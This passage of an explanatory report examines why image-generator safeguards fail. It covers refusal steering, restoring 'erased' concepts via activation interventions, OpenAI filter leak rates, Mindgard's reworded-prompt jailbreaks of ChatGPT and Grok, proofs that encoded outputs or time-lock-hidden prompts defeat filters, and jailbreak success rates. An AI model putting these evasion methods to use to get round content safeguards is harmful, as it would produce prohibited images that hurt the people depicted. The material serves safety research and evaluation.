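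Taken alone, this result is weak evidence. Adding m to the activations of the indirect version produces those of the direct version, so the later layers received much of the same input as they would from the direct version, which the model was known to refuse. At the last layer, this swap would only copy the first word of the answer to the direct version.

In follow-up tests, the researchers split m into two parts, one along the change produced by leaving the claim open and the other perpendicular to it. The first part restored refusal in 11 of 13 cases. The second restored none, and neither did random changes of matching size. When the researchers also removed the component along r at the last two tokens, the first part restored refusal in only 1 case. At least in these cases, then, the main thing the indirect version lacked was a push towards refusal.

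Thirteen is a small sample, and the researchers had picked these cases because they showed the mismatch. Even in a random sample, 12 successes out of 13 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. The researchers also tested a fixed correction, the average of the 13 differences. It restored refusal in 11 of 15 new cases, but it also made the model refuse 2 of 26 harmless messages that it had previously answered. When they averaged only the part that had worked well case by case, it restored refusal in 2 of the 15. They suggest that this part may vary too much between cases for an average to work, or that the averaged correction may have been too weak.

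The explanation also may not apply to gpt-image-2, which behaves similarly but perhaps for a different reason. Qwen3.5-VL-27B was handling text, and a commercial image service might block the direct version with a separate prompt filter that works quite differently.

### Removing the concept instead

Concept erasure is meant to remove a diffusion model's ability to draw something, such as nudity, so that safety doesn't depend on the model recognising a request for it or acting on what it recognises. If erasure worked reliably, it would be a stronger safeguard than refusal training, which left the Janus-Pro models able to draw feet. But researchers have often been able to restore erased concepts.

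The method behind the guidance formula for erasure dates from 2023, and in work first circulated that year, Pham and colleagues recovered supposedly erased concepts by changing the request's numerical representation, without altering the model's weights. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that work from 2025 brought concepts back with visual context or interventions during generation, and that a little further training could also restore them. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes several studies that searched for prompts to recover erased concepts, and concludes from probing work that many erasure methods leave traces of what they were supposed to remove.

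The 2025 work distinguished between avoiding a concept and destroying it. A method that teaches avoidance steers the model away when the concept's name appears, but the model may still be able to draw the concept if something else triggers it. Many methods edit cross-attention, the part of a diffusion model through which the prompt influences the picture. This can break the link between the word "bicycle" and a picture of a bicycle without removing what the model learned about wheels, frames and handlebars. Developers also have a reason to keep the edit small, because they want the model to still draw everything else. Nudity is particularly hard to remove because a model has to learn a good deal about bodies to draw clothed people.

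Shi and colleagues tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts, mainly in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022. They compared the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, to find features that responded to "cat" in the original model but had weakened after erasure. They then added the original model's response on those features to the erased model's activations during image generation. They left the weights and prompt unchanged and tested on scenes they had not used to choose the features.

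How often an erased concept came back varied greatly. Nudity came back in 48% to 77% of attempts, depending on the erasure method, compared with at most 6% when the researchers made random changes of matching size. Bicycles came back in 81% to 100% of attempts, and the cartoon character Pikachu in at most 25%. Monet's style never came back, but other styles came back more often, including Seurat's, which returned in more than half of attempts with every erasure method tested on it.

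These rates somewhat overstate how well the intervention works. The researchers tried two ways of choosing where in the network to intervene and reported whichever gave the stronger result. An automatic detector counted the successes, and some of the pictures showed only fur or another part of the concept rather than a complete cat in the requested scene.

A more basic objection, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the signal they added came from the original model, so it may have supplied the missing concept instead of uncovering it. The experiment shows that the erased models could still turn a signal for "cat" into an image of a cat, but it does not show that they had stored the signal themselves. The failures are also hard to interpret, because another intervention might have recovered Monet's style.

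This intervention requires the model's weights, so a user of a commercial website can only search for an effective prompt or image. Someone who downloads only the erased model would not have the original's responses to copy, although the original of a well-known open model is usually easy to find.

### Extending refusal from text to pictures

There is good evidence that refusal learned in text can be useful for pictures, although the Janus-Pro experiment might suggest otherwise. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) calculated refusal directions from written requests alone and used them to make multimodal models refuse unsafe pictures. This technique, called steering, adjusts a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

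Simply adding more of the refusal direction worked badly. In Gemma 3, one of the models, activations for all kinds of pictures pointed towards refusal, so steering at one layer made it refuse 96.4% of safe pictures. To correct for this, the researchers showed each model randomly coloured images with no content and subtracted the average activations for these images, which made safe and unsafe pictures easier to distinguish. Their method then steers only when the corrected activations point towards refusal, and limits how far it moves them.

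They asked five models to caption about 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe pictures and counted how often the models refused.

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused before steering | Unsafe pictures refused after steering | Safe pictures refused after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% |
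| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% |

Before steering, no model refused more than 0.5% of the safe pictures. Steering increased refusal of unsafe pictures by a large amount for a method that needs no unsafe pictures to set up, and it also increased refusal on videos. But the improvement was uneven. InternVL 3.5 still refused only 11.9% of requests in a video jailbreak test, up from 4.7%. Qwen3.5's accuracy on ordinary questions about images fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on one standard test.

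Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, help explain why the models needed steering. They compared activations for written requests with activations for requests that had the same meaning but used pictures, sound or video. The refusal direction from text still roughly separated the harmful requests that the models refused from those they answered. But the other kinds of input also shifted the activations sideways, and the larger the shift, the more the two groups overlapped. Pictures on their own caused the largest shift.

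Guo and colleagues then subtracted some of the sideways shift. They had defined this shift as perpendicular to the refusal direction, so subtracting it did not itself push the models towards refusal at that layer. But in later layers the activations did move towards refusal, much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. This tests causation better than adding a refusal signal directly, because the models' own later processing produced the effect. It seems that the models had a usable judgement about the harmful requests, but the form of the input kept that judgement from taking effect.

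A version of the correction that adapts to each request cut the attack success rate for picture inputs from 82.1% to 17.1% in the smallest of three models and from 83.8% to 48.5% in the largest. On a second set of attacks, one model's rate fell only from 69.8% to 65.4%. Strong corrections also damaged the models' general abilities, presumably because the shift that interferes with refusal also contains information about the picture.

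The two studies describe the interference differently. D'Incà and colleagues found that pictures push activations towards refusal regardless of what the pictures show. Guo and colleagues describe a sideways shift, because they deliberately removed any movement towards or away from refusal. In both studies, refusal learned from text became more useful for pictures once the researchers removed an effect of the picture format itself.

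A model may not have a usable internal signal of a violation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined two models on pictures and texts that are harmful only in combination, in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. A probe on Qwen3.5-9B sorted 88% of examples correctly into harmless, openly harmful and implicitly harmful. But when the researchers removed the picture, the average probability the probe assigned to implicit harm barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.82. The probe relied mostly on the text, so its accuracy was poor evidence that the model recognised the combination.

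Park and colleagues also tried to change these signals. In LlavaGuard, a model built to judge safety, they could suppress the signal for implicit harm by editing a few features without disturbing harmless examples, but this improved safety only modestly. They found no such edit in Qwen3.5-9B, where small changes had unstable effects and those that suppressed the signal broadly also disrupted harmless examples. A developer who can read a judgement inside a model may therefore still be unable to connect it to a refusal. The comparison doesn't show what makes a signal controllable, because the two models differed in purpose and training.

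All the steering results come from models that take pictures as input and answer in text, so they don't show whether steering would stop a model from generating a forbidden picture. It could plausibly work in a unified model such as Janus-Pro, where researchers could steer the choice between writing a refusal and starting a picture. With a pure diffusion model, they would have to steer the chat model or filter that sits in front of it.

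Steering also depends on whether the model has started to make the right judgement. D'Incà and colleagues' method does nothing when the corrected activations point away from refusal, so it might not help with a rare name that the model has never connected with a forbidden concept.

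## Why filters let prohibited images through

A developer who can't rely on a model to refuse can put filters around it. OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 reports in unusual detail how much such filters catch. OpenAI designed 3,112 prompts to produce violations, had the system generate a picture for each, and used an AI grader to pick out the pictures that broke the rules. OpenAI then checked whether the prompt filter, the output filter or both would have blocked each one.

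### What both filters missed

In instant mode, the standard setting, 685 pictures broke the rules. The output filter caught 87.3% of them and the prompt filter caught 77.2%. At least one filter caught 96.1%, and both caught 68.4%.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both filters | 469 | 173 |
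| Caught only by the output filter | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt filter | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

If the filters' errors in instant mode were unrelated, the number missed by both would be the number of violations multiplied by the two miss rates:

685 × 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 20

Both filters missed 27 of the same pictures, seven more than expected if they failed independently, which suggests that they partly fail on the same cases. The prompt filter caught 78% of the violations that the output filter also caught, but only 69% of those that the output filter missed. Some overlap is unsurprising, since both filters apply the same company's policies and a borderline case is hard for either. But chance could just about explain an excess of seven pictures, and thinking mode shows almost no excess, with 56 expected and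 58 missed.

OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the prompts in instant mode led to a safe output. That figure includes 2,427 pictures that broke no rule, so it would have been 78% even with both filters off. The card gives no false-alarm rate for this test, which makes the 96.1% hard to judge.

### Fewer violations, but the same leak

Thinking mode, which uses safe completion, produced far fewer violations from the same prompts. OpenAI had to run the prompts more than once to collect enough violations to measure recall. Combined recall was lower, at 87.5%. The drop in violations and the drop in recall almost cancelled out, so the share of pictures that broke the rules and got past both filters barely changed.

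Safe completion seems to have removed mainly the violations that the filters would have caught anyway. For every 1,000 pictures, violations that the prompt filter would have caught fell from 170 to 32. Those it would have missed fell only from 50 to 35, and those that both filters missed fell from 8.7 to 8.4. This is probably because the generator and the filters recognise the same requests as bad. If so, the remaining violations are hard for all of them to recognise, which would also explain why recall fell.

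So few pictures were missed that the comparison is imprecise, and the true leak rate in thinking mode could be anywhere from a third lower to 50% higher than in instant mode. Thinking mode still has an advantage that the leak rate doesn't measure. When it softens a request, the user gets a harmless picture instead of a refusal.

### Leaks by category

OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that led to a rule-breaking image being shown to the user for all three models. For Sunburst, it also shows the share of prompts that the safeguards blocked.

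| Category | Blocked, Sunburst | Shown, Sunburst | Shown, Flare | Shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
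| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

With Sunburst, among prompts that did not end in a safe picture, about one in 170 sexual prompts produced a prohibited one, compared with more than one in five prompts about wrongdoing. The gap is in the direction one would expect if abstract rules are harder to enforce. Nudity is visible, while a picture of wrongdoing may be objectionable only because of what somebody could do with it.

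The figures for hate don't fit this explanation, since hate is at least as abstract and only 0.36% of its prompts leaked. But the grader marked 87.7% of Sunburst's results for hateful prompts as safe pictures, compared with 10.4% for sexual prompts. The generator may have softened most of the hateful requests, or the grader may have overlooked insults that a person would notice, and the card doesn't include enough information to tell which.

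OpenAI cautions that the prompts are a fixed set of attacks and don't represent ordinary use, that automated labels can be wrong, and that some categories are small. The extremism category may contain as few as 39 prompts, judging by its reported percentages. A system that showed unsafe pictures 7% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of showing none in 39 attempts. The new models show no statistically significant difference from Images 2.0 in the share of unsafe pictures shown, overall or in any category, so the drop from 1.64% to 1.09% is weak evidence that Images 2.5 shows fewer of them.

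Leak rates also depend heavily on the test. Images 2.0 had a leak rate of 0.87% in its own system card and 1.64% as the baseline here. The prompts differed, and OpenAI may have changed the safeguards or the grading between the two tests.

### A hundred attempts

A miss rate of 1.09% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

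1 − (1 − 0.0109)^100 ≈ 0.67

or about 67%. The attacker would have an even chance after about 63 attempts.

The independence assumption fits an attacker who draws a new prompt at random from OpenAI's test set each time. It fits less well if the attacker repeats one prompt, because some prompts are far more likely to leak than others. Suppose 10% of prompts leak 10.9% of the time and the rest never do. The average is still 1.09%, but an attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times succeeds in just under 10% of cases, because 90% of the prompts never work. Any variation of this kind makes repeating a randomly chosen prompt less effective than the formula predicts.

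Attackers don't choose at random, however. They can keep what nearly worked and change the rest, which raises their chance of success. Developers can lower that chance by suspending accounts after repeated violations. The 67% also counts any violation as a success, so the chance is lower for somebody who wants a particular picture of a particular colleague. Repeating a refused request sometimes works, as Xu and colleagues found with gpt-image-2.

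### A harmless request and a violent picture

Both of OpenAI's tests used prompts written to produce violations, but a case from June 2026 involved a request that didn't mention prohibited content. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* reports that Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, slightly altered a harmless request circulating online. ChatGPT responded with pictures that included a man with a severe head injury and a frightened young woman, bound and gagged. The BBC reviewed examples made with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

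According to The Indian Express, OpenAI traced part of the problem to requests that mention an attached picture when the user hasn't attached one. ChatGPT made up a picture when it should have asked for the file. A prompt filter had little to detect in such a request, because the violent content appeared only in the generated picture.

Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, called the request "perfectly innocent-looking". The account by Malwarebytes (2026), another security company, suggests the altered version was less neutral than that. But Android Authority reported that ordinary users got strange and often scary pictures from the original version, so the alteration can't be the whole explanation.

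The missing attachment also doesn't explain why the output filter let the pictures through. OpenAI's guidance allows extreme gore in some scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts, so the filter can't block all blood, and it may have misjudged the context. ChatGPT titled one of the pictures "Grim crime scene aftermath", so some part of the system had described the content correctly, but the user still received the picture.

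Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and got an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the request, but minor changes to the wording got round the block. OpenAI added further safeguards after the BBC's enquiries, and Mindgard said small changes still worked. Blocking a particular wording is quick but doesn't fix the cause. OpenAI also plans to make ChatGPT ask for the missing picture, which should work better because the generator would no longer invent one.

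Mindgard sells security testing, and the press accounts don't give the number of attempts behind the pictures. The case shows that this kind of failure happens, but not how often. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) says Mindgard reported in July that the same technique worked on Grok. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. The two results are compatible, since if an attack works 5% of the time, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time.

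### Judging a picture before it exists

A prompt filter has to predict what another model will draw. The two models usually learned from different material, so one can associate words with content that the other does not. If a history teacher asks for a field hospital in 1916, a text filter finds only a place and a date. The generator may have learned from photographs of field hospitals, some of which show open wounds, and may draw a wound. The rare expression for feet in the experiment by Aerni and colleagues would cause the same problem, because a filter that had not been trained on the expression would have no basis for blocking it.

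A developer can narrow this gap by using a larger model as the filter, as OpenAI did when it began using a large language model for checks in Images 2.5. This makes every request slower and more expensive, including the harmless ones. Building the filter and the generator from the same model would make their interpretations even more similar, but both would then be likely to miss the same things.

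A filter would sometimes be wrong even if it interpreted every word as the generator does, because generation is partly random. The teacher's prompt might produce a bloody picture once in 200 attempts. The filter must either pass the prompt, which occasionally lets a violation through, or block it, which prevents 199 harmless pictures for each bad one.

An output filter checks the finished image, so it doesn't have to predict what a prompt will produce. It can still lack the facts needed to judge a picture of a colleague's arrest, or miss an insult that comes only from the combination of a caption and a scene. Images 2.5 checks uploads and prompts together, which helps only when the harm is in material the user supplied.

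All these filters also need a threshold. Most of them in effect estimate a probability p that a request or picture breaks the rules, and block it if p is high enough. If a missed violation does M units of damage and a false alarm does A units, blocking is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + M)

Suppose the developer considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The filter should then block every picture whose estimated probability of breaking the rules is above 1/51, or about 2%. A picture with a 1% probability passes, and if the estimates are accurate, one in 100 such pictures breaks the rules. These violations get through even when the filter works as intended, because blocking all such pictures would cause 99 false alarms for each violation stopped, which the developer considers worse than one miss.

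The number of pictures makes this trade-off harder. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), up from the more than 3 billion that OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported in September. Suppose, using invented rates, that one picture in 10,000 breaks the rules and the filters block 1% of harmless pictures. If the filters catch 96.1% of violations, they would let through about 15,600 violations and block about 40 million harmless pictures each week. A lower threshold that halved the missed violations but doubled the false alarms would stop another 7,800 violations and block another 40 million harmless pictures. When violations are rare, a lower threshold that raises the false-alarm rate even slightly blocks far more additional harmless pictures than violations.

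### Proofs that no filter is perfect

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that perfect filtering is impossible in principle for language models. Its three arguments apply to images to different degrees.

One argument about output filters assumes that a forbidden text is still forbidden in code if the reader can decode it. Suppose a filter permits an output x and forbids an output y. A user could tell the model to encode its answer with a code g that turns y into x. The filter can't distinguish this x from an ordinary answer, so if it must block everything that might be a forbidden output in code, it must block x. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted output, so the filter must permit everything or nothing.

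This proof requires a model that can apply any code exactly, and a filter that judges the output without knowing which codes the user knows. An image generator that garbles small details would not meet the first condition, although a system that can also run programs might. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover filters that also consider the user's input, as OpenAI's does. The proof shows only that a filter can't be certain to block every prohibited image, which is an extreme standard, and it doesn't estimate how often filters fail. A picture of a cat could be a coded version of anything, but a developer who accepts a small risk can still allow it.

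Glukhov and colleagues base their argument about input filters on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no general procedure can determine from the text of any program whether the program will behave in a given way. Since a prompt can contain a program, no filter can reliably predict the result of every prompt. Strictly, the theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory, which don't exist, but Glukhov and colleagues cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard on real computers too. The theorem matters less for image generators because they finish after a limited number of steps, so a developer can let one run and inspect the image with an output filter.

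The argument that carries over best is that a user can make a forbidden image from permitted parts. He could ask for a picture of two policemen in one conversation and an empty office doorway in another, then combine them with a colleague's photograph in ordinary editing software. A filter that judges each request separately would have no grounds to block either picture. But the user has to know how the parts fit together, and the generator contributes less as the parts become simpler. In the worst case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, a system has only two permitted outputs, and the user extracts a forbidden output one bit at a time. Extracting a 100-kilobyte picture this way would take 800,000 requests, and the system would have to recreate exactly the same picture each time.

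In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove that, for some language models, no prompt filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, dividing by n after each squaring and keeping only the remainder. With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings give 16. The setter, who knows p and q, can instead divide 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is 60, and keep the remainder, 4. Then 2⁴ gives 16. With very large primes, nobody who knows only n is believed to have a shortcut, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the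 result of the one before.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose between likely next words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the digits to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from one written with truly random numbers.

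No ordinary model does this with its prompts. The theorem shows that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that used a flaw once considered theoretical to steal more than $60 million. One case doesn't show how often theoretical weaknesses become real. Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results, which hold against filters with far more computing time but require a model that shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use.

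The main theorem also assumes that the filter has less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by asking why anyone with an equally powerful filter would still use the untrusted model. For images there is a good reason to, because a language model can be very good at judging prompts but unable to draw. A developer could therefore give the filter as much computing time as the generator, if users were willing to wait.

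The theorem about output filters holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. It assumes that the harm is hidden, so that harmful and harmless outputs look the same to any efficient filter. This assumption seldom holds for gore or nudity, which are objectionable because people can see them. It fits rules about consent and truth better, because a forbidden picture and a permitted one can be identical. In those cases the filter lacks information rather than computing power. Even with unlimited time, it could not determine from a picture of a colleague being arrested whether the arrest had happened.

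Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't ensure safety on their own, and that the model itself has to exercise judgement. Their theorems don't show that a model with better judgement would be safe, and the results of OpenAI's thinking mode are a reason for caution. The mode, which moved more of the judgement into the generator, cut violations by more than two thirds, but about as many as before got past both filters.

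## Why jailbreaks succeed, and how often

Some people look for requests on which every safeguard fails at once. Most theories about why such requests exist come from research on chatbots, and only some apply to the filters around an image generator.

### Competing goals and narrow training

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations that researchers still use, one of which they called competing objectives. A developer trains a chatbot to be helpful and follow instructions, but also to refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict, but an attacker can word a harmful request so that refusing it means disobeying a harmless-looking instruction, which the model has learned not to do. Some attackers claim a respectable purpose, such as education. A developer can't train the model to ignore stated purposes altogether, because a museum that wants a picture of guards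 tormenting a prisoner has to explain why.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous amount of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, so it understands many kinds of request that its safety training never covered. This failure occurred in the Janus-Pro models that refused to draw feet when the prompt used the ordinary word but mostly drew them when it used a rare one.

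These explanations lead to different predictions. A classifier that only labels requests isn't trained to be helpful, so competing objectives can't explain an attack that gets past it, but mismatched generalisation can, because the generator may be able to interpret requests that the classifier can't. If competing objectives are the main problem, a model that gets better at following instructions will become easier to attack unless its developer also strengthens the safety training. If mismatched generalisation is the main problem, adding examples of a neglected kind of request to the safety training should stop the attacks that depend on it.

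A study of verb tenses supports the second prediction. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that chatbots that refuse a harmful request may answer it when the user puts it in the past tense. They believe this happens mainly because past-tense requests are unlike the examples used to train the models to refuse. Further training on past-tense examples could fix the problem.

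Refusals did carry over to other languages and some encodings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents an idea similarly across languages, but has to represent past and present differently. If so, a model can refuse a request translated into another language but comply when only the tense changes. This weakness should matter less for an output filter, because a picture has no tense.

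The two explanations are hard to test separately. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether attacks that fail individually succeed when combined, and presents the results as support for mismatched generalisation. But combining attacks may also put more pressure on the model to be helpful. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two explanations a hypothesis, and says that researchers have a poor understanding of why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

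### Blocking the prompt instead of fixing the weakness

Jailbreaks may also persist because developers block the prompts they hear about without fixing the underlying weakness. According to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), Mindgard, the security company that reported the crime-scene pictures, had previously got ChatGPT to make nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed that vulnerability, but Mindgard's researchers told the BBC they had found another method that still worked.

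If developers mostly block known prompts, published attacks should soon stop working while new variations still succeed. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that developers of commercial systems often patch attack prompts written by people. A test that uses a fixed list of old prompts would then overstate a system's safety against someone willing to experiment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, list low effectiveness among the faults of existing prompt collections, along with narrow coverage and coarse labels. Some of those prompts may never have worked well, however, so this doesn't prove that developers had patched them.

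Blocking a known prompt still does some good. It stops people who copy a jailbreak from social media and give up when it fails, and they presumably far outnumber security researchers.

### Judges that miss violations or invent them

It is hard to find out how often jailbreaks work. Two attack methods published in 2025 had reported success rates of 86% and 31% against DALL·E 3, but the evaluations used different prompts, judges, and ways of calculating the rate.

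Kharlapenko and colleagues, who work for the AI security company White Circle, checked the judges against the team's own labels for about 1,300 generated pictures. The team counted only explicit violations, not borderline cases. This table shows how five automatic judges did on nudity. Each range covers pictures from four commercial generators.

| Judge | Alarms that were real violations | Real violations caught |
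|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 17–71% | 5–24% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 23–63% | 11–77% |
| Q16-CLIP | 16–80% | 9–81% |
| InternVL2 | 19–35% | 79–95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written criteria | 51–68% | 70–91% |

NudeNet, a nudity detector that many earlier studies relied on, missed at least three quarters of the violations. InternVL2, a general multimodal model, caught most of them, but about two thirds or more of its alarms were false. The comparison favored Gemini, because the researchers revised its criteria after seeing its mistakes in pilot runs but ran the other judges with the settings from earlier papers. Even so, between a third and a half of Gemini's alarms were false.

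Outside evidence also suggests that general models are poor at classifying nudity. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* reports that classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified 4.1% to 36% of the nude and sexual content in a set of 36,000 synthetic unsafe images.

False alarms matter most when real violations are rare. Suppose a judge catches every violation but also flags 5% of harmless pictures. If an attack on an unprotected generator produces 500 violations in 1,000 pictures, the judge flags 525, which is nearly right. If the same attack on a well-protected generator produces 10 violations in 1,000 pictures, the judge flags about 60, six times the true number. A judge that works well enough on open models can therefore be useless for commercial ones.

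Using a flawed judge to train an attack makes this worse, because the attack learns to produce pictures that the judge wrongly accepts. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran three earlier methods with their usual judges, then rescored the results with their own Gemini judge. One method's success rate fell from 100% to zero, and another's fell from 55 of 75 prompts to 5. The third had succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts according to its usual judge, but Gemini accepted only 3 of the 990 pictures it had requested. Those 3 pictures came from at most 3 prompts, so the success rate fell from 52% to at most 9%.

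White Circle was comparing these methods with its own attack, RISE, so it had a reason to make them look weak. It also acknowledges that it may not have fully reproduced them, since several depend on private data. But the rescoring is less open to this objection, because both judges scored output from the same runs.

The high published rates are due partly to poor judges and partly to the choice of target. Three other methods nearly matched their published results on the open models their creators had used, but had no human-confirmed successes on DALL·E 3. In a separate test, Kharlapenko and colleagues changed only the strictness of a generator's output filter. An attack trained against the lenient setting succeeded 13.0% of the time at that setting and never at the strict one. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Models, Open Risks* that most studies of image jailbreaks are done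 in the laboratory on a few standard models. Success rates from such studies may be a poor guide to how often attacks work on a commercial service with several filters.

Patching could also explain why old attacks fail on DALL·E 3 today, and these tests can't distinguish the effect of patching from the strength of the filters. Neither explanation applies to the rescored pictures, because they had already been generated.

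### Success rates that people have checked

White Circle's own attack succeeded more often than the older ones, but much less often than their published success rates. Its most effective stage produced human-confirmed nudity for 13.3% of prompts on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Without the human check, the figures would have been 24.4%, 15.8% and 5.1%. Leonardo.ai, a smaller company's generator, produced confirmed nudity for 40.1% of prompts.

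Each prompt was run three times and counted as a success if any of the three pictures broke the rule. The success rate per picture on GPT-Image-2 is therefore between 1.1%, if every successful prompt worked exactly once, and 3.3%, if they all worked every time.

Another reason the figures may be too low is that people confirmed only violations that the Gemini judge had flagged, so any it missed didn't count. In the earlier comparison, it had missed between 9% and 30% of violations.

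These numbers are success rates for an automated attacker with thousands of attempts, which is a reasonable model of a determined person with some technical skill. They don't measure the chance that an ordinary user will see a nude picture. They also don't measure how easily somebody can turn a photograph of a particular person into a nude, because the tests used text prompts.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, tried two published attacks on Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, with 100 prompts per category for each attack and one picture per prompt. The older attack produced harmful pictures from Nano Banana Pro 2% to 4% of the time, and the newer one 25% to 33% of the time. A developer who had tested only the older attack would have badly underestimated the danger. But an automatic judge, Grok 4 Fast, produced these rates,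 and they might be considerably lower if people checked the pictures.

### Whether abstract rules are weaker

If safeguards apply abstract rules less reliably than concrete ones, jailbreaks should succeed more often against abstract rules. White Circle's results for GPT-Image-2 seem to confirm this. Jailbreaks succeeded 3.3% of the time for nudity and 31.0% of the time for hateful or dehumanising images.

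| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hateful or dehumanising | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

People confirmed each success counted in the 3.3% for nudity, but the 31.0% for hate is an estimate. The Gemini judge flagged 51.7% of the hate prompts as successful, and the researchers multiplied this by 0.6, the share of flagged cases that a single annotator had confirmed in a sample. Another annotator might have confirmed a very different share, since people often disagree about such pictures.

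Still, this difference in scoring can't explain the whole gap. It would bring the rate for hate down to 3.3% only if about 6% of the judge's alarms were real. The multiplication may even make the estimate too low, because it uses the share of correct alarms for single pictures, and a prompt with two or three flagged pictures is more likely to have at least one real violation.

The other categories fit the theory less well. Graphic violence is mostly visible in the picture itself, while the meaning of a suicide image depends more on context, yet jailbreaks for violence succeeded more than twice as often as those for suicide on GPT-Image-2. Self-injury was Nano Banana 2's weakest category, but DALL·E 3 almost always blocked it. That contrast is uncertain because White Circle used a different language model to write the self-injury and violence prompts for DALL·E 3. The only pattern consistent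 across all three generators is that hateful images were easier to get than nudity.

That pattern has more than one possible cause. OpenAI and Google both forbid nudity consistently, so they can tune their filters to block anything doubtful. A racist caricature may belong in a history lesson, so a developer who wants to allow that use has to set the filter more leniently. The weakness would then come from the developer's choice of threshold, although the abstractness of the rule makes a lenient threshold attractive.

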